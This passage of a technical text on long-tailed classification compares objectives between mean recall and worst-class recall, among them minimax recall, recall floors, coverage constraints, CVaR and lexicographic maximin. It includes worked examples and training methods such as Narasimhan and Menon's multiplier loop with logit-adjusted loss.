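Machine learning researchers returned to the game to handle a different kind of uncertainty. In federated learning, many phones or other devices train one shared model without pooling their data. The usual method minimises the average loss over all the examples they hold. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) question this target in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, since whether a phone takes part can depend on whether it is charging or online. They imagine a model trained mostly on expensive phones, where 70% of users are technical people, and then used on cheaper phones, where only 5% are.

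One approach assumes that the data at deployment will be a mixture of the training sources, with unknown weights λ, and minimises the loss under the worst mixture. This is a game in which an adversary picks λ and the learner picks the model. If each source holds the examples of one class, the loss under the worst mixture is the loss on the class with the highest loss.

A small example shows that more data would not solve the problem. It has one possible input and two classes. Source A always has class 1, source B has each class half the time, and both supply equal amounts of data. Ordinary training gives class 1 a probability of 3/4, because that is its overall share. The cross-entropy loss is 0.29 on A and 0.84 on B. The agnostic solution gives class 1 a probability of 1/2, and the loss is 0.69 on both sources. This lowers the worst loss from 0.84 to 0.69 but raises the average loss from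 0.56 to 0.69.

Mohri and colleagues also allow a restricted set of mixtures. Because the loss is linear in λ, it always reaches its maximum at a corner of the set, so checking the extreme mixtures is enough. If a designer knows that every site's class mixture lies between those of the original bird collection and the marsh, the guaranteed accuracy is 81.8% for the first bird classifier and 83.4% for the second. This reverses their ranking by lowest recall, and the restricted guarantee seems more sensible whenever someone can defend the limits.

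Guarding against every mixture has a statistical price as well. In the bound that Mohri and colleagues prove on the gap between training loss and true loss, one term grows with

$$\sqrt{\sum_k \lambda_k^2/m_k} ,$$

where $m_k$ is the number of training examples from source k. Treat the classes of CIFAR-100-LT as the sources. When λ equals the class frequencies, the square root is $1/\sqrt{10{,}847}$, and when λ puts everything on a class with five images it is $1/\sqrt5$, about 47 times as large. A worst-case objective leans hardest on the estimates with the least data behind them. Mohri and colleagues respond by penalising mixtures far from the training proportions, which softens the objective.

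Federated learning research still uses this approach. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) models the true distribution as a mixture with unknown weights, which may differ from each source's share of the data.

### Two classes that look the same

So far the argument has moved freely between choosing the classifier first and choosing the class mix first. The order can matter. As Choi and Seo point out for error rates, the general rule is only an inequality, which for recalls reads

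$$\max_h \min_\lambda \sum_i \lambda_i r_i[h] \;\le\; \min_\lambda \max_h \sum_i \lambda_i r_i[h] .$$

Suppose two species, A and B, produce exactly the same photograph, so the classifier only ever has one input. A deterministic classifier must then give every bird the same label. Labeling every bird A gives recalls of 100% for A and 0% for B, and labeling every bird B gives the reverse. The lowest recall is zero either way, so the left side of the inequality is zero. On the right side, the class mix is fixed before the classifier is chosen, so the classifier can always name the more common species. That label is right at least half the time, and exactly half the time when the species are equally common, so the right side is 50%.

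Tossing a coin closes the gap, because a classifier that answers A with probability c has recalls of c and 1 − c, which are both 50% when c = 1/2. No classifier can have a higher worst-case recall, because the two recalls always add up to 100%.

Narasimhan and colleagues show why this works in general. If one classifier has confusion matrix $C_1$ and another has $C_2$, using the first with probability γ and the second otherwise gives $\gamma C_1+(1-\gamma)C_2$. Every point on the line between two achievable matrices is therefore achievable, so the achievable set is convex. Once randomised classifiers are allowed, the two sides of the inequality are equal. By their results, a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic classifiers is enough for an objective that depends only on K recalls, so four are enough for the three birds.

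Finding the right λ also doesn't always determine which classifier has the highest worst-case recall. For the identical species, the best-response rule has a tie at λ = (1/2, 1/2), so always answering A, always answering B and tossing a coin are all best responses. Of these, only the coin toss achieves a lowest recall of 50%.

Real photographs are almost never identical. If exact ties have zero probability at the least favourable mix, a deterministic classifier is optimal. Even if no feature can tell two species apart, a deterministic rule could give each 50% recall, for example by answering A whenever some irrelevant pixel has an even value, so that the pixel acts as a coin toss.

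### When the recalls come out equal

The solution often gives every class the same recall, as with the three normal distributions, but it doesn't have to. At a saddle point, λ minimizes the weighted sum, so only classes with the lowest recall can have nonzero multipliers.

Such a class must produce some inputs that no class with a positive multiplier can produce. Since $\lambda_i=0$, the product $\lambda_i\,p(x\mid i)$ is zero for every input, so the best response can predict class i correctly only on those inputs.

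If the data also include sparrows, which nobody confuses with anything, the multipliers are zero for sparrows and 1/2 for each of the two identical species, and the best achievable lowest recall is 50%. Sparrow recall can be 100%, and lowering it to 50% would make the three recalls equal without helping the other two species. Both classifiers are optimal under the objective, because any sparrow recall of 50% or more gives the same minimum. The designer needs another criterion to choose the better one.

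If every class can produce every input, however rarely, the recalls must be equal at the optimum. A class with a multiplier of zero would never be predicted, so its recall would be zero. But random guessing over K classes has an expected recall of 1/K on each class, so the optimal worst-case recall can't be zero.

In the audit of published methods, PaCo has a mean recall of 58.5% on ImageNet-LT but a lowest recall of zero. The worst-case objective therefore ranks it below a random guesser, whose expected recall is 1/K, or 0.1%, on each of the 1,000 classes. (Measured on 50 images per class, the guesser would also score zero on most classes.) PaCo is still clearly the better classifier, which is a good reason not to report the lowest recall alone.

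In practice, equality is approximate. Gilet and colleagues kept a trained network's features and replaced the usual softmax output with a minimax rule. They tested it on images of skin lesions, breast ultrasounds and retinal scans. With ResNet-18 as the network, the test results were:

| Images | Output rule | Accuracy | Lowest recall | Gap between highest and lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
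| Skin, 7 classes | Softmax | 70% | 0% | 84 points |
| | Minimax | 46% | 17% | 37 points |
| Breast, 2 classes | Softmax | 84% | 50% | 46 points |
| | Minimax | 81% | 81% | 0 points |
| Retina, 4 classes | Softmax | 72% | 24% | 69 points |
| | Minimax | 79% | 68% | 24 points |

The results on the breast images match the theory, with equal recalls and accuracy three points lower. On the retinal scans, accuracy rises. Each class made up between 8% and 47% of the training images, but the test set was balanced, so the class mix changed and protecting against that change helped.

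The results on skin lesions are much less encouraging. Accuracy falls by 24 points, and the worst class still has a recall of only 17%. The lowest recall was 46% on the 1,003 images used to fit the minimax rule, so most of the gain failed to carry over to new images. Only about 1% of those 1,003 images, or roughly ten, belong to the smallest class, which is very little data for learning that class's boundary. Even on the fitting images, the recalls differed by up to 21 points. One likely reason is that the rule sorts the features into clusters and gives every image in a cluster the same label. The recalls can then change only in jumps, and it may be impossible to make them equal without assigning some labels at random.

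The results also depend on the network. With EfficientNet-B7, the lowest recall on the breast images rose only from 41% to 48%, and accuracy fell from 77% to 71%.

### The threshold with the highest lowest recall

The example with one score per item, where head scores centre on 0 and the more widely spread tail scores on 2, can now be completed. At a threshold of t, head recall is Φ(t), which rises with t, and tail recall is Φ(1 − t/2), which falls. The lower of the two is highest where they cross:

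$$t = 1-\tfrac{t}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\tfrac23 ,$$

and both recalls are Φ(2/3), or about 74.8%.

The multipliers follow from the condition that moving the threshold slightly must not change the weighted sum:

$$\lambda_{\text{head}}\,\varphi(t)=\lambda_{\text{tail}}\cdot\tfrac12\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{t-2}{2}\right).$$

At t = 2/3 the two values of φ are equal, because (t − 2)/2 is −2/3 and the normal curve is symmetric. That leaves $\lambda_{\text{head}}=\tfrac12\lambda_{\text{tail}}$, so λ = (1/3, 2/3). A collection with one head item for every two tail items is the hardest for this kind of classifier, and the best single threshold for that collection is right only 74.8% of the time.

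(A second threshold makes slightly more difference here than it did before. Predicting "tail" above 0.75 and also below −2.08 would raise both recalls to about 75.5%, with multipliers of roughly 0.35 and 0.65.)

The table sets this threshold beside the two from earlier, with 99% head items and 1% tail items:

| What the threshold maximises | Threshold | Head recall | Tail recall | Mean recall | Accuracy | Tail precision |
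|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.32 | 99.95% | 25% | 63% | 99.2% | 85% |
| Mean recall | 1.24 | 89.2% | 65% | 77% | 89.0% | 6% |
| Lowest recall | 0.67 | 74.8% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 3% |

Maximising mean recall and maximising the lowest recall are different aims, even with only two classes. Mean recall peaks where a small gain in one class's recall causes an equal loss in the other's. The worst-case objective keeps lowering the threshold as long as tail recall is below head recall, and at 2/3 each added point of tail recall lowers head recall by two points. In the gain matrix, a correct tail item is worth 99 correct head items under mean recall and 198 under the worst-case multipliers.

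Among 10,000 items, moving from 1.24 to 2/3 increases the number of tail items found by about 10 out of 100. It also adds over 1,400 false alarms, bringing the number of mislabeled head items to about 2,500.

In return, the threshold of 2/3 gives an accuracy of 74.8% whatever the class mix. At 3.32, accuracy would fall to 63% if head and tail items were equally common, and to 25% if every item belonged to the tail. But tail items start at 1% of the total, and 2/3 becomes more accurate than 3.32 only when they exceed about 34%, and more accurate than 1.24 only when they exceed about 59%. Even if the tail grew tenfold, to 10%, both higher thresholds would still be more accurate, so uncertainty about the class mix alone would rarely justify choosing 2/3 here.

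## Objectives between the mean and the minimum

Uncertainty about the class mix seldom justifies maximising the lowest recall, but a designer may still want to prevent any class from failing. Even then, the lowest recall is an awkward target, because sampling noise tends to push its measured value below the true one, and a single very hard class can keep it low even if the others improve. Several other objectives give poorly recognised classes more weight than mean recall does, without depending entirely on the worst class.

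### Noise in the measured minimum

Suppose a classifier has a true recall of exactly 50% on each of 100 classes, and the test set has 100 images per class. Each measured recall then varies by chance with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The lowest measured recall is typically about two and a half standard deviations below the true value, or near 37%. With ten classes the minimum would be about 42%, and with 1,000 about 34%.

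This can reverse a comparison. A second classifier with true recalls of 60% on 99 classes and 40% on the last would usually have a measured minimum of about 40%. It would look better than the first classifier, although its true lowest recall is ten points worse.

Minimum recall is uninformative when each class has very few test images. iNaturalist 2018 has three per class, so the measured minimum would almost always be zero even if every class had a true recall of 90%.

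Setting the multipliers from measured recalls also brings the noise into training. A class that scores badly by chance on its few validation images then gets more weight than it should.

### One very hard class

A hypothetical classifier sorts bird photographs into ten equally common classes. Nine are wild species that can always be told apart. The tenth is "captive bird", which contains the same nine species in equal numbers, and nothing in the photographs shows whether a bird is captive. If the classifier answers "captive" with probability p, its recall is p on captive birds and 1 − p on each wild species. Mean recall is highest at p = 0, where it is 90% because nine classes have perfect recall and one has none. Minimum recall is highest at p = 1/2, where all ten classes have 50% recall.

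In the saddle-point form of the objective, captive birds get half of the total weight and each wild species gets an eighteenth. The nine wild species lose half their recall to raise recall for captive birds, which cannot be identified from a photograph. With 99 wild species instead of nine, the mean would fall from 99% to 50% for the same gain in captive-bird recall.

Narasimhan and Menon warned that the worst-case objective can be very restrictive when there are many classes. When they applied it to all 100 classes of CIFAR-100-LT, the network had a mean recall of 34.2% and a lowest class recall of 12%. When they instead used the same kind of loss to maximize the smaller of head recall and tail recall, with the 90/10 split, the two group recalls averaged 45.0% and the smaller was 44.6%.

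The 34.2% weights all 100 classes equally, while the 45.0% is the midpoint of two group means, which gives the ten tail classes half the weight. Weighting the group recalls by class count gives a per-class mean of about 45%. Another table in the paper lists 46.6% for the same objective, but with a smaller group recall of 41.8%, which suggests a different run. By either figure, targeting all 100 classes individually lowered mean recall by 10 to 12 points, leaving it well below the 44.4% of plain cross-entropy. These are single runs with about 50 test images per class, so the 12% is about six images. It is hard to tell how much of the drop came from noise and how much from classes that are hard to classify.

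### Three classifiers to compare

The alternatives are easiest to tell apart on an example. Take five kinds of bird, three from the head and two from the tail, and a test set with 100 photographs of each. Three invented classifiers have these results:

| Classifier | Sparrow (head) | Robin (head) | Heron (head) | Bittern (tail) | Crake (tail) | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 10% | 4% |
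| Q | 85% | 80% | 30% | 75% | 35% | 14% |
| R | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 20% |

P is very good on four classes and nearly useless on crakes. Q is weak on one head class and one tail class. R is mediocre on every class. Since the test set is balanced, accuracy equals mean recall, which is 72% for P, 61% for Q and 46% for R.

### The smaller of head and tail recall

Narasimhan and Menon's substitute objective is

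$$\max_h\;\min\{\,r_H[h],\; r_T[h]\,\},$$

with head recall $r_H$ and tail recall $r_T$ as before. Rangwani and colleagues adopted it for datasets with 100 classes because each class had so few examples. Averaging does reduce the noise: with a true recall of 50% and 50 test images per class, a single class varies by about seven points, but a tail of ten classes by only about two.

There are now two multipliers, $\lambda_H$ and $\lambda_T$, instead of one per class. A correct label on class i has weight $\lambda_H/(|H|\,\pi_i)$ if the class is in the head and $\lambda_T/(|T|\,\pi_i)$ if it is in the tail. The best response is therefore the ordinary correction for class frequency plus one bonus shared by all tail classes. This bonus can shift the boundary between head and tail, but it can't favour one tail class over another.

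A class can fail completely as long as its group does well. With group recalls of 45.4% and 44.6%, up to 49 of the 90 head classes and five of the ten tail classes could have zero recall. In the bird example, Q scores highest, at 55%, because its recall on the other two head birds offsets its low recall on herons.

The cut-off between head and tail also matters more here than in a report of results, since it now decides which classes the training protects. Zhu and colleagues avoid a cut-off by letting protection vary smoothly with class size. Their weighted worst-class error is

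$$\max_i \; \frac{1-r_i}{\sqrt{\pi_i+r_0}},$$

with a small constant $r_0$ to keep the weights from exploding. It is still a worst-case measure, but one tilted towards rare classes. On CIFAR-100-LT, if $r_0$ is negligible, the rarest class has ten times the weight of the most common. Missing a tenth of the rarest class then counts as much as missing every example of the most common one, which would be a strange bargain if the common class were the hard one.

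### A floor under each recall

A designer who can name an unacceptable level of recall can turn it into a constraint:

$$\max_h\;\sum_i \pi_i r_i[h]\quad\text{subject to}\quad r_i[h]\ge\tau\ \text{ for every class } i .$$

(Here τ is the floor, not the strength of logit adjustment.) The multipliers no longer have to sum to one. In Narasimhan and Menon's list of gain matrices, a correct label on class i has gain $1+\lambda_i/\pi_i$. The 1 is the gain for any correct label under plain accuracy. At the optimum, the extra term $\lambda_i/\pi_i$ is zero for classes strictly above the floor.

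In the example with one score per item and 1% tail items, a recall floor of 50% moves the threshold from 3.32 to 2. Tail recall rises from 25% to 50%, head recall is 97.7%, and accuracy drops only from 99.2% to 97.2%. A correct tail item is then worth about 27 correct head items, against 198 under the worst-case objective. Out of 10,000 items, the classifier raises about 225 false alarms, compared with about 2,500 when the two recalls are equal. Most of the loss in accuracy under the worst-case objective comes from raising tail recall from 50% to 75%.

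The floor has to be achievable. With a single threshold, no classifier in this example can keep both recalls above 74.8%, so a floor of 80% has no solution. In the captive-bird example, any floor above 50% is impossible. Once every class meets the floor, the objective again weights classes by frequency, so a rare class may stay at τ if improving it would mean misclassifying a few more common examples. Because of sampling error, a class whose true recall is exactly τ will also fail the check about half the time.

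With two classes, requiring a minimum recall on one class gives Neyman–Pearson classification, an older method that limits the error on one class and minimises it on the other. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) does something similar for groups of people instead of classes, allowing the worst-group error to rise above its smallest possible value in order to improve overall accuracy.

In the bird example, a floor of 25% rules out P and leaves Q ahead of R. At 35%, all three fail.

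### A minimum share of the predictions

Another constraint concerns how often the classifier names each class. Narasimhan and Menon's version is

$$\max_h\;\frac1K\sum_i r_i[h]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i C_{ij}[h]\ge 0.95\,\pi_j\ \text{ for every class } j ,$$

so the coverage of each class must be at least 95% of its frequency. The bird classifier from the start, with 915 sparrow, 81 heron and 4 bittern predictions, would fail on herons, which need 86, and on bitterns, which need 10.

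The gain matrix is no longer diagonal, because every prediction of class j receives a gain of $\lambda_j$, right or wrong, and correct ones receive a further $1/(K\pi_j)$. The constraint does not depend on whether predictions are correct. On a balanced test set, a classifier that called every heron a bittern and every bittern a heron would satisfy it with zero recall on both. Only the mean-recall part of the objective discourages this. An advantage of the constraint is that coverage can be checked after deployment without true labels, provided that the class frequencies are known.

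On skewed data the constraint can protect precision. In the one-score example, the head class must get at least 94.05% of the predictions, so the tail gets at most 5.95%, compared with 11.3% if mean recall alone were maximised. This raises the threshold from 1.24 to about 1.60. The classifier then finds 58 of the 100 tail items instead of 65, but makes about 595 tail predictions instead of 1,130. Mean recall falls by less than one percentage point.

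For datasets with many classes, both groups of researchers again replaced the separate constraints with two, one on the average coverage of head classes and one on the average coverage of tail classes. A classifier can satisfy both constraints without ever predicting a particular class.

In the bird example, each class must receive at least 19% of the predictions. P and Q don't meet this requirement, so R is chosen, with a mean recall of 46%, although it is worse than P on every bird except the crake.

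### The worst-off fraction

Xu, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Class-Weighted Classification*, started from a problem with fixed class weights: a classifier that is best for one set of weights may do badly under another. Guarding against every possible set leads back to the minimum, so they capped the weights. Written for recalls, their objective is to maximise

$$\min_\lambda \sum_i \lambda_i r_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\lambda_i\le\frac{\pi_i}{\alpha},\qquad \sum_i\lambda_i=1 ,$$

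where α is between 0 and 1. They call it label conditional value at risk, after a measure that investors use for the average loss in the worst α of cases. The adversary fills the worst class up to its cap, then the next worst, until the weights sum to one. The result is the average recall over the worst-served fraction α of the examples, sorted by class.

For the bird classifier with recalls of 98%, 70% and 20%, α = 1 gives its accuracy, 94.7%. Any α of 0.01 or less gives its lowest recall, 20%. At α = 0.1, the worst-off tenth consists of all the bitterns and all the herons, and the average is

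$$\frac{0.01\times 20\%+0.09\times 70\%}{0.1}=65\% .$$

Because multipliers act as class proportions, the classifier's accuracy is at least this number under any class mix in which no class becomes more than ten times as common as before.

However, α is a fraction of the examples, not of the classes. Bitterns supply only a tenth of the 65%, so the measure can leave a very rare class almost unprotected. If all classes are equally frequent, α is also a fraction of the classes, and the objective is the mean recall of the worst αK of them. This mean is less noisy than the minimum. In the opening example with 100 classes at 50%, the measured average of the worst ten would be about 41%, which is still too low but closer to the true 50% than the measured minimum of 37%.

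Xu and colleagues proposed a variant with a separate $\alpha_i$ for each class, meant to suit imbalanced data better. By default, they set $\alpha_i = c\,\pi_i$, with $c \le 1$. The cap on $\lambda_i$ is then $1/c$, which is at least 1 and so doesn't constrain $\lambda_i$. The default variant is therefore equivalent to the plain worst-class objective.

They tested both on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land, with seven classes and a simple linear model. With ordinary training, the lowest recall for any class was 48.9%. The capped objective raised this to 49.6% and the default variant to 50.9%, but the default variant also reduced accuracy from 67.3% to 60.2%. Weighting all classes equally gave the worst result, a lowest recall of 46.7%, so giving rare classes more weight does not guarantee better recall for the worst class.

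An average over the worst few classes can still hide failure on one of them. P has the best average over its two worst birds, 45%, even though it scores only 10% on crakes, because it scores 80% on bitterns.

### Geometric and harmonic means

Du and Wu wanted a single average that a very low recall would drag down. One candidate is the harmonic mean from their audit, K divided by the sum of $1/r_i$. The other is the geometric mean,

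$$\mathrm{GM}=\Bigl(\prod_i r_i\Bigr)^{1/K}.$$

In their example, two classes have recalls of 0.01 and 0.99. The ordinary mean is 0.5, the geometric mean 0.10 and the harmonic mean 0.02. The harmonic mean is never larger than the geometric mean, the geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, and all three are at least as large as the minimum recall.

The three means also weight improvements differently. In the ordinary mean, a small gain in recall counts the same in either class. In the geometric mean, its weight is proportional to $1/r_i$, so a gain in the worse class counts 99 times as much. Equal proportional gains therefore count equally, and going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 45% to 90%. In the harmonic mean, the weight is proportional to $1/r_i^2$, so a small gain in the worse class counts 9,801 times as much.

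The harmonic and geometric means don't need a cut-off, a floor or a fraction, and each gives every class some weight. Du and Wu preferred the harmonic mean for judging results but based their training loss on the geometric mean, because the reciprocals in the harmonic mean make it numerically unstable.

If any class has zero recall, the geometric mean is zero, and the harmonic mean is zero by convention. Du and Wu replace zeros with 0.001, but the harmonic mean can depend heavily on the value chosen. If 999 classes have a recall of 50% and one has zero, the harmonic mean is 33.4% with 0.001 in place of the zero and 8.3% with 0.0001. The geometric mean hardly changes, at 49.7% and 49.6%. Both values are close to 50%, so once zeros are replaced, the geometric mean barely reflects one failed class among a thousand.

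### Raising the worst class, then the next worst

Minimum recall depends only on the worst class. Q and R both have a lowest recall of 30%, so they tie. Lexicographic maximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest recalls, then the third-lowest if those are also equal, and so on. It ranks R higher because R's second-lowest recall is 50% and Q's is 35%.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, define the idea for error rates across groups of people. In terms of recalls, let $r_{(k)}$ be the k-th lowest recall and $\mathcal H_0$ the set of all available classifiers. Then for k = 1, 2, …, K,

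$$\rho_k=\max_{h\in\mathcal H_{k-1}} r_{(k)}[h],\qquad \mathcal H_k=\{h\in\mathcal H_{k-1}: r_{(k)}[h]=\rho_k\}.$$

Each round keeps only the classifiers that are best so far. This settles the earlier case of two identical species and an unmistakable sparrow, because sparrow recall must now be 100%.

A small measurement error can greatly change the results the definition allows, as Diana and colleagues show with an example, translated here into recalls. One classifier has recalls of 50%, 50% and 100% on three groups, and another has 49.8%, 100% and 50%. A system may also choose between them at random. The exact rule allows only the first classifier, because any use of the second pushes the lowest recall below 50%. If measurement error makes a lowest recall of 49.9% acceptable, the system can use each classifier half the time, which gives recalls of 49.9%, 75% and 75%. An error of a tenth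 of a point, too small to detect with 50 test images per class, has then raised the second-lowest recall by 25 points and cut the highest by 25.

Their remedy is a definition that allows some slack at each round and limits the total error of every set of k groups, instead of only the k-th highest error. Mixing classifiers can worsen the k-th highest error even when the total of the k highest stays the same. For example, recalls of (10%, 100%, 100%) and (100%, 10%, 100%) both have a second-lowest recall of 100%, but an even mixture has a second-lowest recall of 55%. The two lowest recalls add up to 110% in all three cases. With equally frequent classes, that total is k times the worst-off average in the previous objective.

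Diana and colleagues also prove that an approximately lexicographic solution on the training data carries over to new data if every group has enough examples, but in long-tailed data the tail classes don't have enough. The lexicographic ordering also ranks a tiny gain for the worst class above any loss to better-performing classes. Whether to accept that is partly a moral question about priority for the worse off.

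### How the rankings differ

Here are the scores of the three bird classifiers under each objective:

| Objective | P | Q | R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recall | 72% | 61% | 46% | P, Q, R |
| Geometric mean | 57% | 56% | 45% | P, Q, R |
| Harmonic mean | 34% | 50% | 44% | Q, R, P |
| Mean of the two worst classes | 45% | 32.5% | 40% | P, R, Q |
| Smaller of head and tail recall | 45% | 55% | 40% | Q, P, R |
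| Accuracy with a 25% recall floor | fails | 61% | 46% | Q, R |
| Mean recall with 19% coverage | fails | fails | 46% | R |
| Lowest recall | 10% | 30% | 30% | Q and R tie, then P |
| Lexicographic maximin | 10%, then 80% | 30%, then 35% | 30%, then 50% | R, Q, P |

Most of the disagreement between these objectives comes from how much weight they give to P's 10% recall on crakes. Each objective determines how much good performance on other classes can make up for that recall, and most do so through an exponent, a fraction or a cut-off that nobody chose with crakes in mind. An ecologist or a doctor could judge what a recall floor should be, which is a good reason to prefer that objective where a defensible floor exists and there are enough test images to check it.

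Real methods change places too. Ramasubramanian, Rangwani and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Mixup Fine-Tuning for Optimizing Non-Decomposable Objectives*, scored several methods that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Three of them had these averages over three runs on a version of CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10:

| Method | Mean recall | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Smaller of head and tail recall | Smaller of head and tail coverage (target 0.95%) |
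|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASO | 60.6% | 55.9% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 0.63% |
| CoSSL | 57.9% | 55.2% | 53.7% | 46.3% | 0.51% |
| CSST | 57.2% | 53.5% | 47.7% | 48.4% | 0.99% |

DASO has the highest mean recall and the highest geometric mean, though its lead on the geometric mean could be chance. CoSSL has the highest harmonic mean. CSST, the method of Rangwani and colleagues, was designed for objectives like those in the last two columns and leads on both, but it has the lowest harmonic mean of the three. Its tail classes do well as a group, but some individual classes evidently still have very low recall.

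## Training a network to raise its lowest recall

CSST takes its multipliers from a training loop that Narasimhan and Menon described in 2021 for the worst-case objective and several softer variants. The loop seeks a saddle point by updating a classifier and a set of multipliers in turn. Updating the multipliers is easy, but making them affect a network that already fits its training images is much harder.

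### The alternating loop

Each round has three steps:

1. Measure the recall $r_i$ of every class on held-out images.
2. Raise the multipliers of classes with low recall relative to the others.
3. Train the network for a few steps on a loss built from the new gain matrix, in which a correct label on class i earns $\lambda_i/\pi_i$.

The second step uses exponentiated gradient, a standard update for weights that must stay positive and sum to one:

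$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \frac{\lambda_i\,e^{-\omega r_i}}{\sum_j \lambda_j\,e^{-\omega r_j}} ,$$

where ω is the step size. Suppose that two classes have multipliers of (0.5, 0.5) and recalls of 0.9 and 0.5, and that ω = 1. The numerators are 0.5 × $e^{-0.9}$ = 0.203 and 0.5 × $e^{-0.5}$ = 0.303. Dividing each by their sum gives new multipliers of about (0.40, 0.60).

If neither recall changed, the multipliers would be (0.31, 0.69) after the second round and (0.02, 0.98) after the tenth. Each round shifts more weight to the class with lower recall until the two recalls are equal.

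Each round lowers $\log\lambda_i$ by $\omega r_i$, apart from a constant shared by all classes. The multipliers enter the class scores as $\log\lambda_i$, so in this example each round moves the offset between the two classes by 0.4 in favour of the weaker one. The loop is therefore a form of logit adjustment whose offsets depend on measured recall as well as class size.

Narasimhan and Menon took 32 training steps between updates on the CIFAR datasets and 100 on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The convergence theory covers a classifier that picks at random among the networks from all the rounds. This classifier is awkward to deploy, so they kept only the last network. Doing so usually does little harm, but a case like the two identical species may need the random choice.

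### Why the loop needs held-out images

A large network labels nearly all its training images correctly, including the five images of the rarest class. Every training recall is then close to 100%, so the factor $e^{-\omega r_i}$ is almost the same for all classes and the multipliers hardly change, even if the network mislabels every new image of the rarest class. Narasimhan and Menon therefore measure recall on images that the network has not trained on, an idea they credit to Andrew Cotter and colleagues.

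Narasimhan and Menon held out 5,000 images, divided equally among the classes, or 500 per class for CIFAR-10-LT and 50 per class for CIFAR-100-LT. The rarest class has 50 training images in CIFAR-10-LT and 5 in CIFAR-100-LT, so the held-out set has ten times as many images of it as the training set. In practice, anyone who had those images would want to train on them. They chose a large held-out set so that badly estimated multipliers wouldn't interfere with their comparison of training losses, but it gives the loop an advantage over methods that use no held-out images.

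### Why weighting the loss does little

The gain matrix has to enter the training loss somehow. The obvious way is to multiply each example's cross-entropy by the gain of its class:

$$\ell^{\text{wt}}(y,f)=-\,G_{yy}\,\log\frac{e^{f_y}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}} ,$$

where $f_j$ is the network's score for class j. With unlimited data, minimising this loss gives the best classifier for G. With a limited training set, a large network can bring the cross-entropy of every example close to zero, and a hundred times almost nothing is still almost nothing. A network that fits every training image has a loss near zero whatever the weights are, so the weights barely affect where the boundary between two classes runs.

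Narasimhan and Menon showed this with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They gave airplanes increasingly large weights, kept the other nine classes at 1, and measured test accuracy with the same weights. All their networks had almost no training errors. Weighting the loss did not significantly change the weighted accuracy compared with unweighted training. It slightly improved recall on airplanes but made it much worse on the other classes.

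The same problem appears when the gain matrix has entries off the diagonal. The weighted loss is then $-\sum_i G_{yi}\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to class i. A network that minimises it on the training set gives each training example of class y the probabilities

$$p_i=\frac{G_{yi}}{\sum_j G_{yj}} ,$$

which are row y of the gain matrix, rescaled to sum to one. Multiplying a whole row by ten leaves these probabilities unchanged. Each row belongs to a true class, so giving one class more weight has no effect on what the network memorises. Multiplying a column does change the probabilities, and each column belongs to a predicted class. This matches Narasimhan and Menon's experience that weighting the loss usually works for controlling coverage but not for raising recall.

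### Moving the boundary instead

Their alternative puts the gains inside the softmax:

$$\ell^{\text{LA}}(y,f)=-\log\frac{e^{f_y-\log G_{yy}}}{\sum_j e^{f_j-\log G_{jj}}} .$$

The network trains on the shifted scores and predicts from the plain scores $f_j$. Since $G_{ii}=\lambda_i/\pi_i$, the shift for class i is $\log\pi_i-\log\lambda_i$. With equal multipliers, this is the logit adjustment by class frequency described earlier, at τ = 1. As the loop raises $\lambda_i$, the shift falls, which puts class i at a greater disadvantage in training.

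The same loss can also be written as

$$\ell^{\text{LA}}(y,f)=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\ne y}\exp\bigl[\log (G_{yy}/G_{jj})-(f_y-f_j)\bigr]\Bigr) ,$$

so it is small only if the true class leads every rival by clearly more than $\log(G_{yy}/G_{jj})$. If the gain for bitterns is 100 times the gain for sparrows, a bittern photograph needs a lead of more than 4.6 points over "sparrow" in training. A sparrow photograph has a small loss even if "sparrow" trails "bittern" by two points. New photographs carry no handicap, so an unusual bittern picture whose lead is four points smaller than in training still gets the right label. In exchange, the classifier mislabels some sparrows near the boundary.

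Narasimhan and Menon prove that this loss, too, gives the best classifier for G with unlimited data. That can't explain why it does better than weighting on a limited training set, and they leave the question open. The offset is fixed, so if long training stretches the gaps between scores to 40 points, an offset of 4.6 will hardly matter. Choi and Seo use the same loss but multiply the offset by a constant, because they find that the plain offset is often too small when training examples are scarce.

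For gain matrices with off-diagonal entries, such as those for coverage constraints, Narasimhan and Menon combine the two approaches. They factor the matrix as G = MD, where D is diagonal, and use D for the offsets and M for the weights:

$$\ell^{\text{hyb}}(y,f)=-\sum_i M_{yi}\,\log\frac{e^{f_i-\log D_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{f_j-\log D_{jj}}} .$$

They tested two choices of D on CIFAR-10-LT, aiming to give each class at least 9.5% of the predictions on a balanced test set. With ordinary training, one class received only 5.8% of the predictions. Weighting the loss raised the smallest share to 9.2% but lowered mean recall from 75.4% to 73.9%. The two combined losses raised the smallest share to 9.5% and 9.7%, with a mean recall of about 76%.

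### The 2021 comparison

Narasimhan and Menon compared four training methods by recall. Each cell below gives the mean recall, then the recall that the loop was meant to raise. The second number is the lowest recall of any class for CIFAR-10-LT, and the smaller of head and tail recall for the other two datasets.

| Training | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | TinyImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 75.4% / 58.9% | 44.4% / 7.6% | 31.9% / 1.0% |
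| Logit adjustment by class frequency | 79.0% / 65.8% | 48.9% / 20.0% | 35.0% / 9.5% |
| Loop with weighted loss | 73.1% / 59.2% | 41.5% / 8.3% | 30.6% / 9.8% |
| Loop with logit-adjusted loss | 77.3% / 72.1% | 46.6% / 41.8% | 32.6% / 31.0% |

The last two rows make the cleanest comparison because both use the loop and the same held-out images, and only the loss differs. On CIFAR-10-LT, the loop with the weighted loss has almost the same lowest recall as ordinary training, and changing the loss raises the lowest recall by 13 points. With the changed loss, the loop's mean recall is about two points lower than the frequency-based adjustment's on each dataset.

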